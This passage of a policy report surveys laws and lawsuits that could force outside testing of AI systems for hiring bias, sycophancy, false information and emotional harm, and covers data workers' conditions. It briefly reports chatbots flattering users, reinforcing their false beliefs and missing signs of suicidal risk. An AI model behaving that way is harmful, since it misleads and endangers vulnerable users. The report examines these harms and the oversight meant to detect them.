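Most American rules on AI and employment don't require an outside test. Illinois, for example, has prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions since January 2026 and requires employers to give notice that they use it, according to Cunningham and Witt. Notice may help an applicant suspect discrimination, but it doesn't show whether the AI discriminates.

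Colorado's AI Act, as legislators passed it in 2024, went further. Companies that used AI for important decisions about people would have had to assess the AI for discrimination every year, though they could do this themselves or pay a contractor. In 2025 legislators postponed the law's start from February to June 2026.

The federal government has moved away from looking for this kind of bias. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases of "disparate impact", in which a practice harms one group more than another without adequate justification, even if nobody intended it. Disparate impact is usually the most natural legal claim against an employer that buys biased software, because such an employer seldom means to discriminate. The order didn't repeal the statute, so a rejected applicant can still sue. But an applicant usually has to file a lawsuit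 to see hiring records, whereas a federal agency can demand them before anyone has proved a case.

A second order, in December 2025, told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and criticised Colorado's law by name. Only Congress or a court can override a state law, not a president, but a legislature considering compulsory bias audits now has to allow for the cost of defending them. The order proposed leaving child-safety laws alone, which may be one reason proposals for outside audits have done better when they deal with child safety.

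### Audits for flattery and delusion

In December 2025 dozens of state and territorial attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They were worried about sycophantic and delusional outputs, a problem that GPT-4o had made familiar. Among other safeguards, they asked the companies to let independent third parties, who could include academics and civil-society groups, audit their models for such outputs. They wanted these auditors to be free to examine a system before release and to publish their findings without the company's approval.

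The attorneys general have come closer than any other American officials to asking for what the critics want. Their request covers a harm to users and would apply before release. It would also give auditors more freedom than OpenAI's contracts give its invited testers, who need written approval for their papers. The letter can't compel companies to comply, but they have reason to, because the attorneys general can sue and have warned that state consumer-protection and child-safety laws may already apply.

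Legislators have struggled to turn this kind of request into law. An early version of California's SB 243, which regulates companion chatbots, required regular third-party audits, but the version Governor Newsom signed in October 2025 did not. The law requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and, from July 2027, to report on it each year. The reports will show how often the company referred someone to a crisis service, but not how the chatbot behaved in conversations where it failed to notice the danger.

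In January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a non-profit that advises families about technology, jointly backed a proposal for California that included independent audits of the risks AI products pose to children. OpenAI's support suggests that developers don't object in principle to outside examination of harms to users. But an audit limited to children would reveal little about the risks to adults, such as those who are lonely.

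### What a lawsuit can uncover

Several state attorneys general sued OpenAI in 2026 over harm to ChatGPT's users. A lawsuit can produce evidence that testers can't get by prompting a model, because a court can order a company to hand over internal messages and make its employees testify under oath.

That evidence concerns what the company knew. A tester can establish that a chatbot flatters people, but a court can find out whether anyone measured the flattery before release, who decided to go ahead, and whether the company rejected a safer version because people would have used it less. OpenAI chose to reveal that some of its staff had felt uneasy about the GPT-4o update, but another company might not have disclosed this.

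Court records can also include a real person's conversations over many months, which no test with simulated users can provide. A family that sues may have the whole history, showing when the user first mentioned a false belief and how the chatbot replied each time it came up. The company's logs might then show how many other users had similar conversations.

Each history covers only one case, and lawyers choose cases that will move a jury. A complaint contains allegations that the other side has not yet answered. If the company settles or persuades the judge to keep documents confidential, the public may never see the best evidence.

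Lawsuits also take a long time. In February 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells hiring software, alleging that its tools discriminated against him and other applicants. More than two years later, in May 2025, a judge let him notify other older applicants that they could join the part of the case about age, but the court had still not decided whether the software discriminated. A chatbot company can replace its model several times in that period, so a trial may establish what was wrong with a model no longer in use.

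Lawsuits can't make up for missing tests when victims don't know they were harmed. A family knows when someone has died, but a woman whom the hospital's software scored at 78 instead of 81 receives only a polite rejection. Litigation is therefore more likely to expose severe harm to a few people than slight harm to many.

The most lasting result of a lawsuit may be an order to test in future. When the Federal Trade Commission settled a privacy case with Facebook in 2012, it required independent assessments every two years for 20 years. A settlement with OpenAI could similarly require outside tests for sycophancy. Such tests might still miss serious problems, since journalists rather than the assessors exposed Facebook's Cambridge Analytica scandal in 2018.

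### How well the laws cover each harm

| Law or action | Does it reach the model or the product? | Does it require a test? | Must an outsider do it? | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | The product, perhaps including a general chatbot | Yes, for bias | No, except for some biometric systems | No, because the rules start in December 2027 |
| GDPR | The product, and some models | A risk assessment, but no specific test | No | Companies assess themselves |
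| Digital Services Act | The product, if it is large enough | A risk assessment | An outsider must audit compliance | Not for ChatGPT, whose duties start by January 2027 |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | The product, as an employer uses it | Yes, for bias by sex, race and ethnicity | Yes | Yes, but with weak enforcement |
| Attorneys general's lawsuits | Either | Only if a court or settlement orders one | Only if a court or settlement orders it | The suits date from 2026 |

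The argument that other laws will deal with present-day harms is strongest for bias in hiring. Discrimination is illegal whether or not an employer uses AI, New York City requires outside audits, and European vendors will have to check for bias from the end of 2027. But no other place requires outside tests, and New York struggled to enforce its requirement. None of these rules requires an outsider to test the underlying model, so a bias in a model used in a hundred employers' software could still go unnoticed.

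Whether other laws lead anyone to test for false information depends almost entirely on the DSA. From 2027, vetted researchers could learn a good deal about ChatGPT's answers to voters, at least in Europe. American law offers little comparable, because a wrong answer about polling stations usually breaks no rule.

Manipulation and emotional dependence get more legal attention than they did a year ago, but no law in the table clearly requires outside testing for them. The DSA may not cover ordinary chat, the attorneys general have asked for audits but cannot order them, and lawsuits begin only after someone has been hurt.

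The reply is weakest for the workers who label data and moderate content. None of the laws in the table leads anyone to inspect their working conditions. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees, but it concerns people whose employers use the tools, not those who help build them. The EU's 2024 directive on corporate due diligence is more promising because it requires the largest companies to check their suppliers for human rights abuses, but the EU has since postponed and narrowed it. An annotator in Nairobi who reads violent text all day for a contractor still depends for protection mainly on Kenyan labour law, and on whether a journalist or a union hears about the work.
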